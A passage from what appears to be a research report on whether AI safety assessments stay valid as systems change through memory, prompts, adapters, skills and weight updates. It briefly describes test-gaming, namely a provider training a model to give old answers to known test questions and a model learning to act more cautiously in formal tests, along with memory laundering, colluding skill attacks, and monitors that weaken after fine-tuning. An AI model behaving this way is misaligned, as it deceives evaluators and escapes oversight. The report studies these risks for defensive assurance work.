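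When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. But in one setting it never detected a substitute that was an earlier version of the same model, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

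*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of ordinary prompts that works for any service. Its monitor accumulates evidence that the service has changed and can raise an alarm as soon as there is enough.

These methods show when to repeat safety tests, but not whether a change matters for safety. In one case that log-probability tracking flagged, the probabilities had stayed the same and only the displayed tokens differed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits up text. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a dishonest provider could also train a new version to give the old answers to known test questions. They suggest combining outside monitoring with cryptographic attestation, in which the provider's infrastructure produces verifiable evidence of which configuration is running.

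### State, behaviour and effects

Undoing an unwanted change can mean restoring the state, restoring the behaviour or repairing the effects. In the notation introduced earlier, restoring the state means returning z to z₀. Restoring the behaviour means making p(· | z, x) match p(· | z₀, x) again for the requests that matter. Repairing the effects means correcting what the system's answers and actions caused in the meantime, which may be outside the system.

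Restoring a system's whole state also restores its behaviour, as long as no changes are left over, so checks on a session reset look for leftover changes. Someone can also change the behaviour back without restoring the state. OpenAI did this when it told its coding product not to mention goblins but left the weights that produced the habit unchanged.

Sometimes a rollback should not restore the old behaviour. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that make a mistake partway through a long task. The system returns the agent's surroundings and working context to an earlier point, but keeps lessons from the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. This raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. The lessons have to exclude claims about the current situation, because a statement such as "the file is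 already saved" may be false after the rollback.

Effects outside the system are the hardest to reverse. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update but could not take back the advice the model had already given. Restoring an agent can even cause new harm. If an operator restores an agent to a point before it paid an invoice, and the agent has no record of the payment, it may pay again. Zheng and colleagues, cited by Ding and colleagues, recommend recording such effects and replaying the record after a restoration, so that the agent doesn't send the same request again.

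### The Uniphore experiments

Two researchers at the software company Uniphore measured how far each kind of undoing succeeds. Their company's platform reads records of its agents' failures, writes a proposed fix, has an automatic verifier judge it, and can put it into service with no human author. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, ask when it is safe to leave people out of this loop. They define three measures of how recoverable a change is:

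- **Re-approval, g,** is 0 if someone kept the old version, so that undoing the change only requires writing it back. It is 1 if the old version is gone. The platform must then generate an undo, which needs approval from the same verifier that let the bad change through.
- **Restoration fidelity, ρ,** is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change.
- **Blast radius, β,** is the share of test tasks whose outcome differed while the change was in service.

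The last two need a baseline, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Wang and Qi therefore also ran the unchanged agent twice and compared the runs. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers and updates a database. After their improvement loop revised the agent's system prompt, they tried two ways of undoing the revisions. They either wrote back the saved prompt, or hid the old prompt and had the software that writes revisions produce an undo.

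| Method of undoing | Tasks with the original outcome | Same measure for the unchanged agent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing back the saved prompt | 95% | 95% | None |
| First regenerated undo | 75% | 98% | 23 points |
| Second regenerated undo | 83% | 98% | 15 points |
| Third regenerated undo | 90% | 98% | 8 points |

The saved prompt brought behaviour back to within ordinary run-to-run variation. The regenerated undos fell short by 16 points on average (95% confidence interval 7 to 27). The comparison is limited because Wang and Qi measured the regenerated undos on the 30 tasks used for writing revisions but the saved prompt on 20 others, and because the three undos were close rewrites of one another. The platform's verifier had also rejected all three undos, so their results show what would have happened if it had approved them.

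Wang and Qi measured blast radius by deploying approved revisions on all 50 tasks. Three revisions with complete data changed the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, compared with 8% between two runs of the unchanged agent. The average excess was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 27). Twenty outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 went from fail to pass, so the average pass rate barely moved. An operator watching only that average would have missed nearly all of the change. Restoring the old prompt afterwards would not have helped customers whose requests had already failed.

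Wang and Qi's rule lets a change go live without a person's approval only if it meets the recoverability condition (g = 0) and the verifier's measured strength reaches a set minimum. Verifier strength is how well the verifier agrees with a trusted reference, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the score of a verifier that always gives the same verdict. If either g or the verifier's strength is unknown, the platform refuses the change and records what was missing.

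A fault in Uniphore's own platform shows why the verifier needs measuring. Before fine-tuning a model, the platform used a second model to score the variety of the training data, with instructions to give lower scores to data dominated by a few tasks. In the deployed setting, the second model gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and reported no error. Wang and Qi exposed the fault when they deleted all information about balance from the input and the score stayed the same.

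Under the rule, Uniphore's platform applies edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills without human approval. Weight updates need human approval even though the platform keeps the previous adapter, because Uniphore considers the model that verifies them too unreliable. If nobody has kept the earlier weights, a person must approve the update however reliable the verifier is.

Wang and Qi tested only prompt edits, in simulated conversations. Their conclusions about tools, skills and weights follow from their definitions, not from experiments. They expected weaker verifiers to choose worse changes. The airline results were in that direction, but the effect wasn't statistically significant, and confirming it would take about 220 test tasks instead of 20. They also give no general value for the minimum strength a verifier needs, and their analysis excludes attackers and agents that deliberately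 misbehave.

The rule has two further gaps. It sets no limit on blast radius, so it treats an agent that drafts emails the same as one that issues refunds, unless the operator raises the minimum verifier strength for the refund agent. Wang and Qi's description of an agent also leaves out memory, listing only weights, prompt, tools and skills. Tallam had saved the old instructions, so g was 0, but restoring them did not fully bring back the agent's earlier behaviour because of its memories.

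### Why deleting a memory may not remove its influence

Suppose CodeBot saves a note that mistakenly gives a live server's address as the address of the team's test server. Over the next month it writes a project summary that repeats the address, a plan for Friday's release, and a reusable script that sends code there. Even if a user then deletes the note, CodeBot can still send unfinished code to the live server, because the summary, plan and script no longer depend on the note.

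Deleting a memory often removes one copy but leaves summaries, search indexes and other material that the system derived from it, which Ding and colleagues describe as a general weakness. Some products only rank old memories lower in search, so the right question can still bring them back. In tests by Jung and colleagues that the survey cites, memory systems almost never carried an update or removal through to the entries that depended on it, scoring 3% and 1% on two such tasks.

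The survey examined 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that only 27 had any rollback mechanism. That count combines different abilities: restoring stored facts, reversing a partly finished series of steps, and reversing effects outside the system, such as payments. Ding and colleagues think reversing outside effects is rarer still. The count covers published research, so it is weak evidence of how many commercial products have rollback.

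*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing what a bad memory has influenced. While the agent works, the software records which memories and observations each claim, plan, action and new memory relied on. Once someone has identified a faulty memory, the method follows these links forward and collects everything that may depend on it. It keeps items that also have independent support, deletes the faulty memory, and quarantines unsupported memories that still carry specific facts from it. It then repeats only the steps needed for a corrected answer.

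In CodeBot's case, the method would start from the false note and trace it to the summary, the plan and the script. If the plan also cited the company's server list, the method would keep the plan. This check is lenient because one sound source is enough to keep an item, even if that source supports only part of it. The server list might confirm the release date but not the address.

On 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, the method gave a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model decided what to repair. It preserved every sound memory and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the researchers reused the repaired memory store, the original failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. On 50 harder cases adapted from another benchmark, the method succeeded 68.0% of the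 time, compared with 54.0% for the next best method. The failure returned in 5.9%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the higher recurrence to repeating fewer steps. The quarantine rule may also contribute, because it searches for numbers, identifiers, dates and status terms from the faulty memory, so a derived note that rephrases the error without any of these stays active. A correct answer straight after a repair is weak evidence that the cause is gone.

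The method also works only if someone has already found the faulty memory and the links were recorded from the start. If the records are incomplete, it will miss some of the damage. However, Ding and colleagues note that a log nobody can alter, though excellent for tracing a memory's influence, makes it impossible to honour a request to delete the personal information in it.

Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of self-evolving agents that recovery is harder to prove than an attack, because one successful attempt shows that an attack works, while showing recovery means checking every place where the bad influence could resurface. They found little research on repairing derived material or retesting an agent after it resumes learning. An assessor should therefore ask the repaired CodeBot about server addresses in several new sessions, including some after it has written new summaries.

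### Restoring weights

Weights have no readable entries to trace, so changes to them may seem permanent. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that directly changing a model's shared weights is "structurally irreversible". The same weights support many behaviours, so training for a new purpose becomes entangled with the model's existing abilities.

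Konduru calls a change structurally irreversible if no general procedure can restore the old behaviour without a saved checkpoint or retraining. A developer who saved a checkpoint can load it and recover the exact earlier weights, so the claim of irreversibility applies only when nobody kept a copy.

Konduru's experiments don't extend the claim further. They measure recovery with the score

RF = 1 − D(f₀, f_rec) / D(f₀, f_adapt),

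where f₀ is the original model, f_adapt is the changed model, f_rec is the model after the attempted recovery, and D measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. For directly altered weights, Konduru kept no copy and the attempted reset changed nothing. The two distances were therefore equal, and the score had to be 0. If Konduru had saved the original weights and loaded them, the same formula would have given 1.

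In Konduru's adapter experiments, the base weights stayed fixed while the adapter changed the model's behaviour, and fully removing the adapter restored the original outputs to within numerical precision. Konduru tested only two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but the result should hold for larger ones, since removing an adapter leaves the base weights unchanged. The adapter can no longer be removed if the developer merges it into the base weights to make the model run faster and keeps no separate copy of either.

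| Method | What comes back | What it loses or leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | The exact earlier weights | Every later improvement to the weights |
| Detaching an adapter | The base model | Everything the adapter taught, good and bad |
| Removing one learned behaviour | Ideally, the model as it would be without that training | Possible traces of the behaviour, and possible damage to others |

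Restoring a checkpoint can discard useful work if each update builds on the last. Suppose a developer starts each month's training from the previous month's model and discovers in June that February's training introduced a fault. Going back to the January model removes the fault, but it also removes four months of later work, including any training against newly discovered ways around refusals. The restored model may therefore be less safe than the faulty one in some respects.

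Other parts of the system may also have changed. Staff may have rewritten the prompt for the newer model, and an adapter trained on the June weights may work badly with the January ones. If the developer restores only the weights, the result may be a combination nobody has tested. Customers can go back to an older hosted model only if the provider still offers it. The customers whose requests Together AI redirected could not restore the old Mistral model by choosing its name.

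To keep the later improvements, a developer can try to remove only the unwanted behaviour, which is called machine unlearning. The goal is usually a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. Such a model may never have existed, so there may be no checkpoint to compare with. The most direct comparison is with a model retrained without the data, but unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining.

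Ding and colleagues cite several reasons for caution. Spohn and colleagues argue that if unlearning changes only a model's visible answers, someone can recover the supposedly forgotten concept by rephrasing the question. Yu and colleagues show that the result of unlearning depends on the order of the training stages, so matching a retrained model requires a record of the full training history. According to Zhang and colleagues, a dishonest provider can keep using data it claims to have removed and still pass a test meant to verify the removal.

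Most of this research concerns the influence of particular data, but a habit such as flattery may come from thousands of ratings, none of them objectionable by itself. A developer who expects to have to remove a behaviour later would do better to train it into a separate adapter and save the base weights. Detaching the adapter then removes the behaviour, along with anything else trained into it.

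## Which combinations break the premise of a fixed model?

The fixed-model premise breaks when a change can alter the answers that a safety claim covers and reaches users before anyone has assessed it. Lasting changes that a system or its users make on their own usually meet both conditions. Most adaptation moves a model into configurations that evaluators have never tested, so an assessor has to decide whether the old results still apply. Detaching an adapter, however, can return a model to a configuration that they have tested.

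### When an old assessment still applies

The conditions in this part are this report's own synthesis and use the state notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues. Let C(z) mean that a safety claim is true of the system in state z. Let T be the set of states for which the assessors have evidence, because they tested either the state itself or a representative sample of states like it. Let R be the set of reachable states, meaning those the system can get into through the adaptation that its design and operators allow. R includes z₀ and every state that can be reached from it through updates that the rule U can make from the inputs and feedback the product accepts, through edits that people are free to make, or through any combination of the two.

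The claim is about the system in use, so C(z) has to be true in every state that answers a user. For any such state, there may be evidence from before the release, or from a test after the release but before the state answers anyone. If nobody has tested the state, someone needs an argument that connects it to a tested one. An old assessment therefore remains usable under any of three conditions:

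- **Coverage:** the tests covered the reachable states, so R lies inside T.
- **Irrelevance:** the change can't affect the claim, so C(z) = C(z₀) for every z in R.
- **Assessment before use:** someone assesses each new state for this claim before it answers a user, so T grows ahead of the system.

Waiting for complaints meets none of these conditions, because it makes the first users of a new state its testers.

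The same change can leave one claim intact and undermine another. Suppose a firewall blocks all traffic from CodeBot to a company's live server, and CodeBot can't edit the firewall's rules. The claim that CodeBot can't send code to the server is then true whatever is in its memory or weights, so irrelevance holds. But a single note in memory can make it false that CodeBot asks for permission before scanning a network, so for that claim the assessor needs coverage or a new assessment.

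### Ten mechanisms

The verdicts in this table apply only to the claim that a system refuses harmful requests about as often as it did in its assessment. Each row assumes a particular design.

| Mechanism and assumed design | Persistence | Scope | Controller | Inspectability | Reversibility | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history: the text of the current conversation | One session | One session | The user, and the authors of anything the system reads | Readable in full | A new session restores the starting state, unless the product saved something elsewhere | Holds if the tests included conversations as long and as hostile as real ones |
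| User memory: the system writes notes about one user | Across sessions | One user | The user and the system | Readable notes with effects that are hard to predict | Deleting a note may leave summaries based on it | Breaks, unless the tests covered memories like those of real users |
| Document-store update: staff replace a company's manuals | Until someone replaces them | One organisation | The deploying organisation | Staff can compare old and new documents | Exact, if staff kept the old documents | Holds only with evidence that such documents don't affect refusals; an automatic feed of outside text weakens that argument |
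| System-prompt edit: a company rewrites its assistant's instructions | Until someone replaces them | One organisation | The deploying organisation | Easy to read, but only tests reveal the effect | Exact, if someone saved the old text | Breaks until someone tests the new prompt, because one sentence can alter many answers |
| Customer adapter: a company trains one on its own data | Until the company detaches it | One organisation | The deploying organisation | Unreadable, but testers can compare the model with and without it | Detaching it restores the base model | Breaks for that company until someone tests the adapter; holds for everyone else |
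| Scheduled retraining: a full assessment precedes each release | Until the next release | All users | The developer | Broad tests can compare the two checkpoints | Exact, if the developer saved the old checkpoint | The old result expires, but a new one replaces it before anyone uses the new weights |
| Gated training on user feedback: each checkpoint has to pass automated tests, as at Cursor | Until the next release, with changes building up | All users | The developer and the users | As for scheduled retraining, but with far less time | As for scheduled retraining, but later improvements disappear | Holds only if the tests measure refusals and compare them with the original baseline |
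| Ungated online learning: weights update during use | Changes build up with no planned end | One user or all users | The users and the system | Testers have no stable version to examine | Only as far back as the last saved checkpoint | Breaks, because new weights answer users before any test |
| Shared agent skills: agents write procedures that other agents reuse | Across sessions | One organisation or all users | The agents, and the authors of what they read | Readable, but the origin may be missing | Deleting a skill may leave others derived from it | Breaks, unless someone assesses each skill before sharing it |
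| Self-edited agent code: an agent rewrites the program that runs it | Until the next edit, with changes building up | One agent or every copy | The system | A comparison of versions reveals each edit | Exact, if old versions are out of the agent's reach | Breaks, unless each version has to pass a check that the agent can't alter |

User memory, ungated learning, shared skills and self-edited code all break the premise of a fixed model because they make lasting changes that begin to affect answers before anyone has assessed them. In gated training, the model also learns from users, but developers who test for the right things can keep their assessment of the model up to date.

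The other dimensions affect how much work a change creates and how much harm it can do. An easily reversed change can still break the premise, because an operator who has kept every old version of an agent's code may still be running an untested version.

Short persistence also offers only limited protection. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of self-evolving agents that text kept in the prompt for a single call can still trigger an irreversible tool call. Chat history gets the most favourable verdict in the table because evaluators can imitate long conversations before release. If they tested only short ones, that verdict does not hold either.

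### One difference can change the verdict

Suppose evaluators test CodeBot with a private memory for each user, including accurate notes that some users have permission to scan the company's network. They find that CodeBot scans only for people who have permission. The company then pools the memories of its 100 programmers and changes nothing else, so CodeBot's state for each person depends on all 100 programmers' sessions instead of only that person's. CodeBot can now retrieve one person's permission while working for another, so the finding no longer applies.

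Single-user tests can miss this completely. In the hospital and Slack experiments of Yang and colleagues, the agent failed only after borrowing from another user, so it would have passed every task if each user had been tested in isolation. The damage depended on what the agent borrowed. On one hospital collection, another user's definition of a term changed 89% of later results, a data-processing rule changed 67%, and a way of working changed 64%. On Slack, data-processing rules changed only 20%, probably because messages seldom involve calculation.

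Software can restore the separation between users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which an agent disclosed one user's entries to another because it searched a store they shared. Splitting the store by user blocked the disclosure, as did filtering entries by owner or checking the owner of each search result. With any of these in place, an assessor can argue that other users' entries don't affect this user's answers, but the argument has to cover every channel that could carry information between them. The survey also describes agents that passed their goals to later agents through shared files after researchers had disabled the memory feature.

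Two weight updates can differ only in whether the updated model is tested before use. Fazl Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical CodeBot that learns from users' reactions while it serves them. When it refuses a request, some users object that they test security for a living, and many are telling the truth. CodeBot learns that an objection usually comes from someone with a legitimate purpose, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

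Shao and colleagues measured a similar decline when they trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps on tasks the models had generated themselves. The share of safe responses to harmful requests, measured every ten steps, fell as training went on. A gate between training and release would not make the weights at step 150 any safer, but it would let the developer withhold them from users, who would otherwise get them immediately.

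Release tests can confirm only the claims they cover. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its release tests because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI later added such tests and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Barez raises the harder problem that a model which keeps learning might learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously there than with ordinary users. It would then pass the release tests every time while its everyday behaviour got worse.

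Undoing a prompt edit returns a system to its assessed state only if someone saved the old prompt. For example, a company might rewrite CodeBot's prompt on Friday and find on Monday that CodeBot has stopped giving security warnings. The new prompt was untested whether or not anyone kept the old one. If an engineer can restore the old prompt, the old assessment applies again as long as the rest of the system is unchanged. Otherwise, the engineer has to write a replacement, which creates a third state that needs its own tests. In Uniphore's experiments, saved prompts brought back the earlier behaviour, while regenerated prompts did not fully restore it.

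### Acceptable changes that combine badly

Each change can meet its own test and still cause trouble alongside another. Suppose a company allows CodeBot to comply with at most 5% of harmful requests. One team tests a new adapter with an empty memory, and another tests a full memory on the base model. These are invented compliance rates:

| | Empty memory | Full memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adapter | 2% | 4% |
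| With the adapter | 4% | 15% |

Both teams measure 4% and approve their change, but customers get the combination, which complies with 15%. If the two effects had simply added up, the rate would have been 6%, which is already over the limit. The other nine points are the interaction between the changes. With r for the compliance rate, the first subscript for the adapter and the second for the memory (1 if present, 0 if absent), the interaction is

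r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀ = 15 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 9 points.

Such an interaction could arise if the company trained the adapter on its own support tickets, where every instruction came from a colleague. The adapter would learn to follow any instruction in the context window. This would do little harm while the memory was empty, and without the adapter, the base model would ignore most of the instructions in a full memory.

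The GPT-4o update came close to this pattern. It combined changes that had each looked beneficial, and users' stored memories sometimes made the result worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes related trouble with Claude Code in March and April 2026. The company had added a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing found no problem. After the release, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic concluded that the instruction had harmed coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, and withdrew it after four days.

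Two earlier changes had also made Claude Code worse. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and it fixed the bug on 10 April. The two problems overlapped for twelve days, so some users had both while others had one or neither. Anthropic reports that the overall effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline, and that its tests didn't reproduce it at first. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find, and one of them, a display change, hid it in most sessions. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt.

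Items in a single store can also interact. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe an attack called ColluSkill, in which several installed skills, each incomplete, together reconstruct a harmful procedure. Another study they cite, EvoBreak, found that individually harmless experiences can become harmful when an agent retrieves them as a set. A reviewer who approves skills or memories one by one would miss both problems.

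The number of entries an agent retrieves can also affect its behavior. When Zhao and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent more records of harmless tasks at a time, it carried out more unsafe requests. An engineer who raises the retrieval limit from three entries to ten can change the refusal rate without adding anything to memory, even if they regard the limit as a performance setting.

Testing every combination is possible only for small systems. Suppose a company can run CodeBot with either of two model versions and any of three prompts, with or without an adapter, with an empty or a full memory, and with old or new manuals. That makes

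2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations.

Starting from the assessed version and changing one part at a time covers only seven of them. Software testers often aim to cover every pair of settings instead, and here six configurations are enough:

| Prompt | Model | Adapter | Memory | Manuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | Off | Empty | New |
| A | New | On | Full | Old |
| B | Old | Off | Full | Old |
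| B | New | On | Empty | New |
| C | Old | On | Empty | Old |
| C | New | Off | Full | New |

Any two settings from different columns appear together in at least one row. For example, the second row runs the adapter with a full memory, so these tests could have caught the 15% rate. They can miss a fault that occurs only when three settings are combined, such as the adapter, a full memory and prompt B.

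The method also treats a "full" memory as a single state, though no two users' memories are alike. If a memory consists of just 20 possible notes, each present or absent, it has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions, and the 48 configurations become about 25 million, too many to list in a test plan. The company could sample them or restrict what memory may contain, for instance to fixed fields for language, time zone and coding style. Restricting memory gives the assessor far fewer states to examine and makes it easier to argue that none of them affects refusals.

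### Are changes to weights different in kind?

Barez's essay separates retrieval from learning more sharply than the table does. In the essay, a system that uses memory or document retrieval only looks things up, while learning during use changes the model itself. If a system retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete it, which Barez compares to correcting a reference. Barez compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery, since it has to be done without damaging anything else, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

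Barez's other reason is that models don't store safety training separately. The weights that make a model refuse also help it write code, so training on code can overwrite the refusals. Shao and colleagues saw this in their computer-use model, which refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before its self-training. Afterwards it carried out the instructions and, they report, completely lost its caution about phishing. A document about programming wouldn't normally do so much damage to unrelated behavior.

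These are good reasons to treat weight updates with special care, but they concern how far a change spreads and how hard it is to repair. The distinction between weights and context is much less useful for deciding whether an old assessment still applies. A memory can change a frozen CodeBot's answers before the next release, although Barez holds that an evaluation of it stays valid until then.

Zhao and colleagues repeated household tests every 20 steps and found that stored experience alone made models carry out a larger share of harmful requests. The share rose early and stayed high, and none of the seven models returned to its starting level. Safety continued to decline in longer runs of more than 800 steps. Lasting memory can therefore produce the kind of gradual drift that Barez expects from changing weights.

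Barez proposes checking for drift by testing whether the internal features that produce refusals are still present after each update, but acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet. Even with those tools, a check of the stored weights would have found nothing wrong in Zhao and colleagues' agents. The check would have to examine the model while it was reading its memories.

Text can also be harder to repair than the comparison with a document suggests, because the harmful part may be hard to recognise. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) examines "memory laundering", in which an agent reuses a summary of earlier material. The summary can look harmless while steering the agent's answers, so a person reading the memory may see no reason to delete it. Chen and colleagues cite an attack on skill libraries that poses a similar difficulty, in which an agent imitates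 a malicious skill, saves its own version under a new name, and retrieves that version for later tasks.

Text also gains influence as it moves through a system. The survey gives the example of an instruction to choose the fastest option for a user even if it costs more. On a web page, the instruction is a stranger's remark. Saved as a preference, it personalises one user's results. As part of a skill, it becomes a rule for similar tasks, and as a template for tool calls, it can determine what the agent buys. The wording and the model's weights stay the same throughout, but an assessment of the instruction as web page text doesn't cover its use as a purchasing rule.

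A weight update can be easier to manage than changes to skills that agents share. A developer who tests each new checkpoint and saves the old ones always has a tested version to run. But if a company's agents write and share skills and it keeps no record of which skill came from which, it may not know what to delete or which earlier state was safe. Barez's distinction is most useful for planning repairs.

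### Does testing the worst case cover later change?

Another response is to test the worst version of a system that anyone could produce, instead of tracking individual changes. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, before OpenAI released the weights and anyone could retrain the model. They trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they used hacking challenges in a programming environment.

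The resulting models still scored below OpenAI's o3, which fell short of the level OpenAI classes as high risk in those fields. At most, they added slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

If the most dangerous version that experts can build remains below a threshold, versions that emerge from ordinary use should remain below it too. One test can then replace tests of many states, which satisfies the coverage condition with little effort. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this practice has much the same aim as their proposal to map the behaviours a learning system can reach. They object that it ignores information about how people will use a particular system, which could help predict how that system will change.

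The argument works for capability because more capability never makes a task harder. In a standard formula, the chance of success on a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is a positive number for how sharply success depends on capability. As θ rises, p can only rise. If θ_max is the highest capability in any reachable state, no reachable state has a better chance at a harmful task than the formula gives for θ_max.

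Tendencies don't follow this pattern. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models a tendency, or propensity, with a window, because a system can do badly with too little of a trait or too much. The formula for capability is the special case with no upper limit. For example, with too little caution, CodeBot scans networks without permission, and with too much, it refuses to help a professional check her own, so no single extreme is the worst case for both problems.

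Nor does the extreme say much about ordinary use. Suppose CodeBot refuses 98 of 100 malicious requests at release, and a version trained to comply refuses none. The test has established that a user's CodeBot might, after a year of adaptation, refuse anywhere between none of the requests and nearly all of them. Everyone knew that already. By contrast, suppose that maximum training raises CodeBot's score on hacking challenges from 20 to 30 out of 100, and that the company considers 60 dangerous. The company has then learned something useful about every version below 30. (These figures are invented too.)

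A capability score can't fill the gap, because it is a poor guide to how a model tends to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general ability, as rated on a public leaderboard, with how safely they behaved, and found a correlation of about 0.10. If the relationship were linear, ability would account for about 1% of the variation in safety. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't show how a single model's tendencies change as it adapts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, adds that unsafe tendencies can emerge without anyone teaching them. Its only test of the model's tendencies checks whether the model contradicts what it knows, and the report calls this test an initial step.

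A worst-case limit on capability also holds only if the testers' training brings out at least as much ability as anything that happens later, and only for the domains tested, so a result for biology and hacking doesn't extend to, say, fraud. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some of them, the agent's earlier attempt at the harmful task had failed only because of formatting, and the agent had since learned the right output format. This explained 18% to 39% of such cases in the household tests, depending on the model. Training for maximum capability would probably have fixed the formatting, so a worst-case test could have revealed these unsafe responses in advance, but a test of the model as released could not.

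Training can't reveal what a system will later have access to, such as a password that a user saves in its memory. A low maximum score on hacking challenges supports the claim that CodeBot can't break into a well-defended network by skill alone. But someone still has to control which passwords and tools it receives, and the claim that it asks permission before using them needs evidence from the states the system reaches in real use.

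## What must an assurance case show for each kind of change?

An adaptive system's assurance case has to cover its changes as well as the version evaluators tested. What the case must show depends on what a change can affect and when someone can judge it. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, sort adaptations into four types on this basis. They wrote about machines that adjust to their surroundings, such as delivery robots, but much of the scheme also applies to AI products.

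### One water heater, four designs

Diemert and Weber's example is a heater that heats flowing water to a temperature set by an operator. A controller regulates the heating power, and separate software adjusts the controller so that the water reaches a new target temperature within 60 seconds. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for more than two seconds.

| Type | When it applies | Water heater | What the assurance case must show |
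|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference (Type 0) | The change can't affect any safety function | A separate monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds if the water leaving is above 90 °C | The monitor works, and no adaptation can interfere with it |
| Static assurance (Type I) | The change affects safety, but engineers defined every option beforehand and showed that it is safe wherever the system may operate | The software picks from ten controller settings that engineers have analysed and simulated | Every option is safe in all those conditions, the software uses no others, and switching is safe |
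| Constrained assurance (Type II) | Engineers defined every option beforehand, but each is safe only under stated conditions | One aggressive setting is safe only for fast-flowing water below 2 °C | The same as for static assurance, but within the stated conditions; also, during use, that the conditions hold and that any departure from them is unlikely or does no harm |
| Dynamic assurance (Type III) | Nobody can define all the options beforehand, so the system judges each one during use | The software redesigns a neural network and installs it if it passes a set of simulations | Beforehand: adaptation is reasonably safe on the available evidence, the judging procedure is suitable, the system rejects options it judges unsafe, switching is safe, and the system responds to warning signs. During use: new evidence for each option, and live measurements |

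Switching needs its own argument because a heater can be unsafe while it moves between two safe settings. For example, the water could overheat if loading a new setting leaves the heating element running uncontrolled for three seconds.

Machine learning requires dynamic assurance only when it produces options that nobody has examined. Software that learns which of the ten approved settings works best still falls under static assurance, because even its worst choice is safe.

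Diemert and Weber tried the scheme only on this heater. They acknowledge that the scheme may be missing a type, or that its duties may be too weak or too demanding. They would probably recommend the separate monitor for a real heater. The other three types matter when no monitor can catch the hazard, or when the monitor itself adapts.

### What a monitor has to be independent of

Engineers also use monitors in a broader design called Simplex, where a trusted monitor watches an unverified advanced controller and switches control to a simpler, verified one when necessary. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice to industrial plants, describes a variant whose checks don't need access to the advanced controller's internals.

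With the firewall from the earlier example, CodeBot could learn each programmer's preferred style and still be unable to reach the live server, so non-interference fits this case. It fits claims about what CodeBot writes much less well. The same weights and memory that hold a programmer's style also affect refusals, and no instrument measures the danger in a paragraph of security advice the way a thermometer measures temperature. The fallback is also less obvious, because a heater can shut down safely but an assistant that refuses every doubtful request is of little use. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt Simplex to agents as an open question, since their failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored procedures instead of broken hardware.

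Pacchiardi and colleagues object that developers tune monitors on the released version of a model, so monitoring also relies on the premise that the model stays fixed. How far this objection applies to a given monitor depends on whether the monitor's accuracy relies on how the adapting system works.

| Monitor | What it checks | What happens when the system adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall or spending limit | Whether an action crosses a fixed limit | It still works if the system can't alter it |
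| Toxic-language filter | The wording of an answer | It mostly still works, because the system's learning doesn't change which language is toxic |
| Filter for dangerous technical help | The content of an answer | It may miss kinds of help that the released version couldn't give |
| Risk forecaster | What the agent is likely to do next | Its forecasts may become wrong as the agent's habits change |
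| Reasoning monitor | Signs of trouble in the model's written reasoning | It may raise false alarms or miss new kinds of failure |
| Activation monitor | Patterns in the model's internal values | It often becomes less accurate after fine-tuning |

The risk forecaster *ProbGuard* (2025) can monitor any agent because it makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions. But its forecasts come from a probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour, which may need to be updated if the agent changes.

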